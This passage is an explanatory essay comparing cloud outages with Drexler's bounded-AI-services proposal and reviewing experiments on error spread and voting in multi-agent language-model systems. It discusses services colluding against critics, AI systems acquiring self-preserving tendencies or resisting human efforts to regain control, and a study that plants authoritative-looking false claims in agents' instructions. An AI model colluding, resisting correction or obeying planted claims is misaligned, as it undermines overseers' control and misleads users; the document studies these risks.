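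A retry budget needs only a counter in each client, and if it goes wrong, it mostly allows too many retries or too few. Automatic failover moves traffic between whole groups of servers, so a mistake can overload servers that were working. Failover is still worth having, but it needs much more testing, limits on how much traffic it can move at once, and an off switch for engineers.

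## What does the proposal for bounded AI services claim about errors and predictability?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed building advanced AI from separate services, much as engineers build large online systems, partly to make the AI safer. He called the proposal Comprehensive AI Services and wrote the report at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

He describes modern software services as "a model for how complex information services emerge and evolve". If they are a model for how AI services will develop, their outages are also evidence about at least some parts of the proposal.

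### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler was responding to a common picture of advanced AI as a single agent pursuing some goal in the world. Many long-term goals would give such an agent reason to keep itself running, gather resources and prevent changes to its aims. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this argument, known as instrumental convergence, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

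In the alternative picture, AI consists of services that each perform a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. A translation service, for example, takes in text and returns text. It may need to know a lot about chemistry or sport to translate well, but it has no goal beyond translating the text it is given. Gathering resources for next year would not improve the translation, however intelligent the service was.

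The services could do any kind of work as a collection, because some of them would develop new services. If nobody had yet built what a client needed, these services would discuss the request, then design, train and test a system and monitor it in use. Each service could stay fixed after release, since an AI system can learn during development and then run without learning more. Developers could therefore test the same version that clients would use.

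Drexler uses engineering design as an example. One component talks to the client, another turns the conversation into technical specifications, and a third generates possible designs, simulates them and scores the results. Others store useful designs and screen the finished ones. He argues that an all-purpose agent would have to do the same kinds of work, but hidden inside a single system. He considers how finely to divide the work a matter of convenience, and one reason to divide it is that separate modules help to isolate faults.

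### What keeps a service within its task

Drexler argues that optimizing an AI system harder for a bounded task makes it less dangerous. Optimizing a translator for quality and low cost removes abilities that translation doesn't need, just as designing a car for racing removes room for passengers. He writes that well-optimized components of this kind will have no spare capacity for plans such as world domination.

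The argument holds only if the task has limits in space, time and scope, and the measure of success penalizes resource use and unintended effects on people. Retries show how hard it can be to get those penalties right.

Suppose a completed payment is worth 1 to the shop, an attempt costs k, and the attempt succeeds with probability q. Another attempt is then worth making whenever

q > k.

If k is 0.001, checkout should keep trying even when only one attempt in a hundred succeeds. But when the payment service is full, as in the sale, retries don't get any more payments through, so checkout should not retry. The right value of k depends on how busy the payment service is, which checkout can't see. A developer who optimized checkout using the value of k for ordinary conditions would get a service that did its own task very well but helped to overload the payment service.

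Drexler's conditions cover this case in principle because they include a charge for resources, but somebody has to realise that the charge must rise during an overload.

He also proposes controls at the boundaries between services. Developers may not understand how a neural network works inside, but they can decide what information it receives, how much computing power it has and whether it remembers earlier tasks. These limits also apply to groups of services, since no component can pass on information it doesn't have. Developers can also watch which services a system calls. A system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food. A call to a service for making nerve poisons could trigger a warning.

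Such controls limit the information a service has and what it can do, but they don't make its answers correct. The shop's currency service can return yesterday's exchange rate while staying within its task, budget and time limit.

Drexler relies more on competition to deal with errors and deception. Several services would propose answers, and others would look for faults in those answers. He thinks a conspiracy among the services would be fragile if there were many of them, they had different training and information, and they had no memory of earlier rounds, because a single honest critic could expose it.

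Some services are harder to classify than a translator. A personal assistant that remembers its user for years, and that developers train to keep the user satisfied, has a task with no obvious end. Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

### What happens when services are combined

Drexler expects unintended and perverse interactions among some sets of services to be "a routine occurrence". He also warns that some combinations of stable, optimized components could behave in unexpected, harmful ways, and he lists the conditions for this as a subject for research. Farahbakhsh and colleagues do roughly that kind of research in their work on components that each stabilize alone.

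He is still fairly optimistic, partly because he thinks avoiding bad combinations of stable parts should be easier than confining an agent that can rewrite itself and may be working against the people trying to control it.

He also expects plenty of warning, arguing that large failures rarely come before smaller ones, just as small aircraft crashed before large ones did. Developers would see which designs produced surprises and learn to avoid them.

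The cloud record supports this for kinds of failure, since Facebook's engineers described a self-sustaining overload in 2010, long before the largest outages in this account. It is less reassuring about whether a particular system will give warning. Huang and colleagues' MongoDB database recovered from one brief cut in processing power but not from a slightly larger one, so an engineer who had seen only the smaller cut would have concluded that the database coped well.

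Pooled experience is another of his reasons for optimism. If one development team receives error reports from N copies of a service and promptly fixes the cause of each new error, the chance that any given copy will encounter that error is at most 1/N. With 1,000 copies, that is 0.1%.

Pooled learning works for self-driving cars that meet an unusual situation one at a time. It would not have helped Google in June 2025, when the regional copies of Service Control crashed almost together, leaving too little time to use the first crash to protect the others. Pooled learning can even make such failures more likely, because it gives every copy the same faults.

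### Four separate claims

The idea that bounded services would make AI safe combines four claims:

1. Each service is bounded.
2. An error stays inside the service where it arises.
3. People who understand the parts can predict the whole.
4. The whole does not act as one agent with goals of its own.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A system could consist entirely of bounded services and still spread errors, or it could be unpredictable without having any goals.

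Drexler argues at length for the first and fourth claims. He is more cautious about the second and third, writing that modularity helps to isolate faults and makes systems "more understandable and predictable". It is a stronger claim that errors will always stay local, or that the whole system will be predictable rather than just more predictable, and that claim is hard to reconcile with his own expectation of routine perverse interactions.

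| Claim | Drexler's position | What cloud outages can test |
|---|---|---|
| Each service is bounded | Practical tasks have natural limits, and optimization can reinforce them | Very little, because cloud services are already bounded |
| Errors stay local | Modularity helps to isolate faults | Whether overload, delay and bad data spread |
| The parts predict the whole | Modular systems are more predictable, but bad interactions will be routine | Whether engineers who know the parts foresee what they do together |
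| The whole is not one agent | Tendencies of the whole do not amount to a will | Almost nothing |

Cloud outages provide little evidence about the first claim because the services involved are ordinary programs, and programmers decide what they do. AWS's Enactor had a very narrow task, which was to apply a plan to a list of addresses. Its part in the October 2025 outage shows that a bounded service can contribute to a failure, but not whether developers could hold a very capable AI system to a task that narrow.

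The second claim is the easiest to test. If it means that errors always stay local, one clear case of an error spreading refutes it, and there are many such cases. Most involve load or delay, but a few involve bad data, such as the invalid account data that locked customers out of AWS's Support Center. Public reports mostly cover serious incidents, so they can't show what share of errors spread.

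In the third claim, "predictable" could mean fully predictable or more predictable than the alternative. Outages are strong evidence against the first meaning. AWS's engineers knew what the Planner and the Enactors did, but the combination still surprised them. To test the second meaning, we would need to compare the failures of microservice systems with those of equally large single programs that did the same jobs. Hardly any such programs exist, and a monolith that size might well surprise its engineers more often.

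### Whether the whole has a goal

The fourth claim matters most to Drexler, since his main target is the idea of a single powerful agent. He points out that there is no standard way to combine the goals of several agents into one. Even perfectly rational agents can compete until all are worse off than they needed to be. A client can also consult one service and then its rival, which would be impossible if they were a single agent.

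He does expect the whole system to have "tropisms", his term for general tendencies that nobody planned. People keep software that is useful and doesn't disrupt its own operation, so over time AI services will tend to preserve themselves. Services that provide value will also acquire resources. The world economy shows the same tendencies, and he thinks it would be wrong to infer from them that the economy has a will.

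Metastable failures illustrate how a system can be very hard to bring back under control even if nothing in it is trying to resist. Microsoft's gateways failed again each time engineers restarted them. The defect and the waiting traffic explain this without any goal, although from outside it might look like resistance to repair.

The difference would matter during the repair. A retry storm ends when engineers cut the load far enough, because the loop has no other way to continue, but an agent with a goal might respond by trying something else. Cloud outages give engineers no experience of that, so a good record of recovering from them would not show that people could regain control of AI services that had begun to act together like an agent. Drexler says that coupled services might develop risky agent-like behaviour and that the conditions for avoiding it need further study.

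### One model behind many services

When Drexler wrote the report, he expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. But one large language model can translate, summarise and write code, and he has since accepted that this weakens his argument that a single general system would be harder to build. He still thinks the services picture fits, because developers adapt general models to particular tasks. He is less reassured about goals, since a language model can play the part of an agent with dangerous aims if someone prompts it to.

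General models also create a shared dependency. A company might build a translator, a planner and a critic on the same model and run them as separate services, each with its own task and budget. The three would run independently but share the same hidden weaknesses, as Microsoft's gateways did.

This affects the checks that Drexler relies on. Suppose three critics each miss 10% of the errors in a proposed answer. If they miss errors independently, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. But if half of the errors each critic misses are undetectable by any critic built on that model, at least 5% of all errors get past, however many critics of the same kind the company adds.

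Drexler asked for critics with different training, knowledge and roles, so this objection applies more to a cheaper version of his proposal than to the proposal itself. But the cheaper version may be more common, because adapting an existing model costs much less than training a new one.

### Where AI services could be worse than cloud services

Most cloud failures make a service unavailable. A customer who can't pay knows it at once, and the company usually finds out within minutes. AI services can also fail by returning a plausible wrong answer, which may go unnoticed for much longer.

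Suppose the shop handles 800 payments a second. If its payment service stops for ten minutes, 480,000 payments fail. A wrong exchange rate in the currency service could affect more payments, even though every service appears healthy. If a tenth of payments use that rate, the error affects 80 payments a second, or about 6.9 million in a day.

Restarting the currency service would not correct those payments. In most of the outages described so far, engineers could clear the queues, restart the servers and return the system to roughly its earlier state. But once a wrong answer has gone into a report, a design or another service's records, somebody has to find every place it reached. Cloud systems have this problem too, but it could be the usual kind of failure for AI services that pass research findings or plans to one another.

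The standard defences would do little about it, because they respond to late or missing answers or to an overloaded server.

AI services may also have vaguer interfaces. The checkout service sends the payment service an amount in a fixed format, and a program can reject a message that doesn't fit. Services built on language models often exchange prose, which can be grammatical and still have different meanings for the sender and the receiver. In Lewis and Fowler's example, two services define "customer" differently, and that mismatch would be harder to detect if neither service had a written definition.

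### Where the comparison is unfair to AI services

A unified AI would also run on distributed infrastructure. To serve many people, its operators would run many copies in data centres, behind load balancers, with shared systems for naming and identity. A power cut like the one in London could stop it, and its clients could start a retry storm, so such failures aren't a reason to prefer one design over the other.

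An outage counts against bounded services in particular only if it comes from dividing the work by task. Google's example of three layers that each make four attempts meets this test, because the 64 requests arise only because separate services each handle failures in their own way. The frozen Microsoft gateways mostly don't meet it, because they were copies of one program doing one job. Many outages are a mixture. In the October 2025 AWS outage, the first fault came from copies of the same program interfering with each other, but the damage then spread through services with different tasks.

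Speed is another difference. The shop's payment service gets stuck because its clients give up within seconds and try again. A client that needs a bridge design by next month has no reason to send the request four times in a minute, and a person can check the design before anyone builds the bridge. Much of the work Drexler has in mind, such as research and long-term planning, is similarly slow. AI services that call one another thousands of times an hour would be much more like the shop's services.

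AI services might also notice problems that ordinary programs miss. A load balancer can't determine why a machine failed its health check, but a capable AI service might work out that the machine was only waiting for its network settings and leave it alone. It could also flag an exchange rate that looked wrong, though it would probably miss one that was only a day out of date.

Such judgement would add a new kind of controller to the system. That controller would make its own mistakes, and Hochstein's conjecture about reliability mechanisms would apply to it too. AI systems differ in how well they catch one another's errors, and researchers have begun to measure this in experiments with groups of AI agents.

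## Do errors in systems of AI agents stay where they start?

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents divide a task and pass results to one another. One agent might research a topic, another write a report and a third review it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that plans a step, carries it out with a tool such as a web search, observes the outcome and repeats.

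Errors can spread through a system of AI agents when one agent accepts another's wrong output and builds on it. Agents can also fail together because a model or tool they share is overloaded or out of service. Researchers have studied the spread of wrong output much more closely than these shared failures.

### When a shared model or tool fails

AI services can fail when the services they depend on fail, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's email tools did during Microsoft's outage and the Gemini models did when Google's safety filter broke. An agent can't do its work while a service it needs is down, however good its model is.

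Neither case shows that agents make outages worse. Showing that would require an incident in which agents' retries kept a model or tool overloaded, and there is little public evidence of such incidents. None of the outages described so far was clearly of this kind, and none of the experiments below measured how much load agents put on the services they share.

The conditions for a retry storm exist in systems of agents. Three layers of agents that each make up to four attempts could turn one question into 64 searches, just as three layers of ordinary services could. Agents might also be harder to restrain than ordinary programs, because an agent whose search fails may reword it and try again. The server would probably treat the new wording as a new request, so a limit on retries would not count it.

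Reliability tests can even favour agents that retry a lot. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures for single agents. One of them, fault robustness, compares an agent's accuracy in normal conditions with its accuracy when testers inject faults such as timeouts:

accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1.

An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% with faults scores 0.75. Retrying can raise the score, and it makes sense if the faults are random. But the score measures only the agent's own success, so an agent that retried ten times could score very well even if a thousand copies of it would keep an overloaded tool from recovering.

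Limits on retries are also hard to enforce when the agents belong to different organisations. Google can tell its own programs not to retry, but it can't rely on another organisation's agent to obey. In a report for Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures beyond any single organisation's control.

### One false claim in six frameworks

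Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested how far a single false claim spreads. They set up three or four agents in each of six frameworks (software packages for building multi-agent systems). They put the claim, a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, in the instructions of the agent that started the work. They then counted how many agents repeated it or relied on it, excluding any that mentioned it only to reject it.

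| How the agents were connected | Framework | Average share of agents that used the claim |
|---|---|---|
| In a chain, each passing its work on | LangChain | 89.2% |
| In a chain | MetaGPT | 100% |
| Through a coordinator | LangGraph | 100% |
| Through a coordinator | CrewAI | 100% |
| In one shared conversation | AutoGen | 100% |
| In one shared conversation | CAMEL | 100% |

The teams included reviewers, but having an agent whose job was to check the work did not reliably stop the claim.

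How far the claim spread depended heavily on where it entered. In the two frameworks with a coordinator, a claim planted with the coordinator always spread to the whole team. A claim planted with one of the workers instead had an infection rate of 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The coordinator is a kind of shared dependency, because every worker reads its output.

Repetition also helps a claim to spread. In the researchers' model, each agent that uses the claim has a chance β of passing it to a given reader in each round. A reader of m such agents then picks it up with probability

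1 − (1 − β)^m.

For five agents that all read one another, the estimated β is 0.37, meaning one source would pass the claim on 37% of the time. Four sources together would do so 84% of the time, even if all four got the claim from the same place. The estimate comes from a test with a random codeword, so it measures how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they accept a false statement.

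Agents can also drop a claim, with a chance δ per round. The model predicts early growth when

β × ρ > δ,

where ρ is a number calculated from the pattern of connections. It is 4 for five agents that all read one another, so the left side is about 1.5, far above the estimated δ of 0.025. But ρ is zero for any one-way chain, because nothing an agent writes ever comes back to it. The rule therefore never predicts growth in a chain, although the claim reached nearly every agent in the two chain frameworks. It can warn of loops in which agents reinforce one another's mistakes, but a mistake that is simply handed down the line needs no loop.

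This experiment probably overstates how far ordinary mistakes spread, because it put the false claim in the instructions, which developers train language models to follow. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a false claim as a plain message between agents, it rarely reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs.

When the same sort of claim was presented as an official requirement or an urgent warning, it reached the final result in 77% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. The agents did filter what they received, but how authoritative a claim looked strongly affected what they let through. An honest mistake could also look authoritative, for example if a coordinator included it in a confident summary.

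### Catching an error and stopping it

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that sits between the agents. It splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. Depending on the setting, it checks some or all of the uncertain ones against a collection of reference facts. If it finds a false claim, it holds the message back and prompts the sender to rewrite it.

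Across three frameworks, this kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% of runs on the lightest setting and 94% on the strictest. Asking each agent to review its own message before sending it kept the claim out in only 32% of runs.

Checking claims did little to contain the error unless the program could also block them. When the researchers let the program check claims but not hold any back, the final result was free of the false claim in 3.1% of runs, about the same as the 2.2% with no defence.

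Blocking also has drawbacks. The strictest setting used about 57,600 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per usable result, compared with about 12,700 for self-review. Two other defences kept the claim out in 76% and 79% of runs, but they disrupted the work so much that only 16% and 11% of runs produced a usable result free of the claim. A circuit breaker has roughly the same drawback, because it protects a service by rejecting requests to it.

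The two stricter settings also need a reference collection for looking up the truth. The researchers built one themselves, which is practical for a known set of tasks, but a team of agents doing original research would often have nothing comparable.

### Errors that faded along a chain

In another set of experiments, errors mostly shrank. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3. Each agent after the first received the original question and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new version.

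The researchers split every answer into claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 to 1, which rises as the claims lose support from reference facts. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
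| It stayed wrong | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
| It was right, and the next agent spoiled or removed it | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

The agents therefore corrected errors much more often than they amplified them. But factual accuracy, which the researchers scored separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The agents seem to have removed some correct material along with the errors.

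The fall in the hallucination score is also hard to interpret, because the main experiment appears to have used the models in a fixed order. GPT-5.3's average score across all its answers matches the average for first agents, and Llama 3's matches the average for third agents. The score might have fallen because Llama 3's answers score better at any position in the chain.

A further test, which ran the three models in all six orders, helps separate the two explanations. GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.42 when it answered first, and the chains that ended with it finished at 0.326 and 0.338, so seeing the other models' answers did seem to help it. The improvement was a little over half as large as in the main experiment.

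These results are compatible with the spread of the false claim through six frameworks. A model that has learned about photosynthesis can correct another agent's mistake from its own knowledge, but it can't tell that way whether a company has moved its data, so it must either check or trust the message. Agents that divide up work will often face this choice, since one reason to divide work is that each agent then needs to know only its own part. Jamshidi and colleagues also asked their agents to improve an answer, whereas agents in a pipeline usually use the previous result for a different task.

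### An error that everyone receives

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared an error that enters at one agent with the same kind of error in material that several agents share. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, including a chain, a debate and a vote, on questions that required combining facts from several documents.

A factual error given to one agent reduced the system's accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while an error in the shared input reduced it by 16 to 27 points. Some of this gap is expected because more agents receive the shared error. Still, the small loss from a single agent's error is good evidence that a multi-agent system can absorb a local mistake, though much of that protection disappears when the mistake is in a source the agents share.

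The largest of the three models had the highest accuracy in every arrangement before the researchers added errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points in the multi-agent systems when the shared input was wrong. The loss also depended on how the agents were arranged. With the oldest model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when all the agents exchanged messages, but only from 34% to 28% when they worked through rounds of feedback.

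Yu and colleagues then asked whether measurements of individual agents could predict how far an error would spread through the whole system. They ran each task with and without an error and measured how much of the difference in an agent's input showed up in its output. They then combined these measurements along the paths between agents. In the simplest case, if one agent passes on half of a difference and the next passes on 40% of what it receives, the final answer carries

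0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2,

or a fifth of it. Where several paths lead to the final answer, their contributions add up.

The method was good at ranking conditions by how strongly errors would spread. Its predicted rankings had correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured ones, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a simpler method that ignored the steps in between. But the method was only slightly better than the simpler one at predicting exactly how strongly errors would spread, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26.

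This supports the idea that dividing a system into parts makes it easier to analyse. It also made repairs easier. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, their method identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that only looked for the largest local change. In a separate repair test, restoring the instructions of a single agent chosen by the method raised accuracy from about 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%.

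However, the researchers measured agents that were already working together. An engineer planning a new combination would have only separate tests of the parts, and these results don't show that those tests would be enough.

### Why voting works

Instead of relying on one agent to check another, a system can have several agents do the same work and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

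3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

If three agents are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, taking a majority vote lowers the error rate to 2.8%. With five agents, it falls to about 0.9%. The actual rate can be lower, because the formula assumes that all wrong agents give the same answer. If their answers differ, no wrong answer gets a majority and the system can ask again. Voting only helps when the agents are usually right, though. If each of three agents is wrong 60% of the time, the majority could be wrong nearly 65% of the time.

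Voting helps most in long tasks, provided that the agents vote after each step, before any of them builds on a mistake. An agent that is wrong once in 1,000 steps has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake, and practically no chance of completing a million. With three independent votes on each step, the error rate falls to about three in a million, and the chance of a perfect million-step run is 5%. With five votes, the error rate is about one in 100 million and the chance rises to 99%.

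Meyerson and colleagues (2025) put a version of this into practice in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs, with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a language model for one move at a time and accepted a move only when it led every other by a set number of votes. The system made every move correctly.

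This is a clear success for dividing a task into small, bounded pieces, but the puzzle was unusually well suited to the method. Every move had one correct answer, an agent needed very little information to find it, and the researchers supplied the strategy. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a similar design for business tasks, with several models voting on each small action. If five voters are each wrong 5% of the time, a majority of them would be wrong only about 0.12% of the time, again assuming their mistakes are independent.

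### What the voters share

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested voting as a way to extract official hazard warnings for chemicals from the European Chemicals Agency's website. Three different models each read the pages for nine substances ten times, and the system kept a warning if a majority of the models reported it.

| | Completed runs | Runs with a wrong answer |
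|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90 | 30 |
| Majority vote | 90 | 1 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 mistakes. It was far more reliable than the weakest model but did not beat the best one, which was right every time. A company that knew in advance which model was best would have gained nothing from the other two. In practice it might not know, and nine substances are too few to settle the matter.

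The result was partly luck. Gemini's seven mistakes all concerned one substance, and Qwen's 30 concerned three others. If the substance Gemini got wrong had been one of Qwen's three, the two models would have outvoted GPT-5-mini seven times. All the mistakes occurred among the seven substances with more than one warning, so the chance of such an overlap was three in seven.

Qwen was wrong in all ten runs on those three substances and right in every run on the other six. Asking it three times and taking a vote would therefore have corrected nothing. Rabanser and colleagues have a measure that captures this, called outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

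(2p − 1)².

An agent that is right half the time scores 0, while one that is always right or always wrong scores 1. Voting among copies of one model can remove inconsistent mistakes but not consistent ones. The million-step system could use the same model for every vote because its remaining mistakes were mostly inconsistent.

Using different models helps only if they don't make the same mistakes. Tunctürk and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a certain share of the best agent's failures has a cause that makes all the agents fail together. For three agents that are each wrong 10% of the time, their formula gives:

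| Share of failures with a common cause | How often the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| All | 10% |

A common cause of error can also lie outside the models. In the full system, one agent finds the web page and another takes pictures of it before the three models read it. The experiment used correct pages saved in advance, so it did not test these earlier steps. If the first agent had opened the page for the wrong chemical, all three models could have read it perfectly and agreed on the wrong warnings, and their unanimous vote would have made the answer look especially trustworthy.

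Tunctürk and colleagues argue from the system's design that copies of the last agent cannot correct an error they all receive from an earlier agent. Yu and colleagues measured much larger losses when errors entered the shared input, which is consistent with this argument.

The software that counts the votes is also a shared dependency. If it fails on 5% of tasks and the majority is wrong on 2.8%, the whole system fails on about 7.7%, which is closer to a single agent's 10% than to 2.8%. Adding voters can't bring the system's failure rate below 5%.

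### The call that never came back

The vote's only wrong answer began with an outage. A call to Gemini failed three times with a "service unavailable" error, which left only two models. In that situation, the system kept a warning only if both models reported it. Qwen missed a warning, so the system dropped it, although GPT-5-mini had read the page correctly.

A failure to answer had become a wrong answer, and it did so through a rule that someone had written to keep the system running. If two agents each miss a warning 10% of the time and both must report it, the system loses it

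1 − 0.9² = 19%

of the time. With all three voting, the figure would be 2.8%, and with one agent working alone it would be 10%. Losing one voter made the system worse than having no vote at all.

Only three of the 270 calls failed in this experiment, so the damage was small. In an outage at a model provider, every vote that relied on its model could switch to the two-agent rule at once. The system would still answer at its usual speed, so response times would not show that the answers had become less reliable. It would be safer to withhold the answer or ask a person when a vote is missing, though people might then face a large backlog.

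### A team or a single agent?

A multi-agent system may contain errors well and still do worse than one agent would have done alone. Jamshidi and colleagues compared their three-agent chains with simpler methods on the same subjects:

| Method | Hallucination score (lower is better) | Factual accuracy (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| One agent that revises its own answer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
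| One agent with reference documents | 0.33 to 0.35 | 0.80 to 0.82 |
| Chain of three agents | 0.27 | 0.77 |

The chain made the fewest unsupported claims but was also the least accurate. Someone who mainly wanted correct facts would have done better to give one agent documents to consult.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) made a much broader comparison, covering 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising the agents. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts in parallel, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which every step depended on the ones before, all the teams did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Models have since improved, so the size of these gaps may have changed.

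The planning result seems to conflict with the million-step puzzle, which was also a long sequence of dependent steps. The results probably differ because of what the agents had to pass on. In the puzzle, a short description of the discs contained everything the next agent needed, and a vote could check each move. A planning agent may also need to know why earlier agents made their choices and which options they ruled out. If the message leaves something out, the next agent can follow it exactly and still make a mistake.
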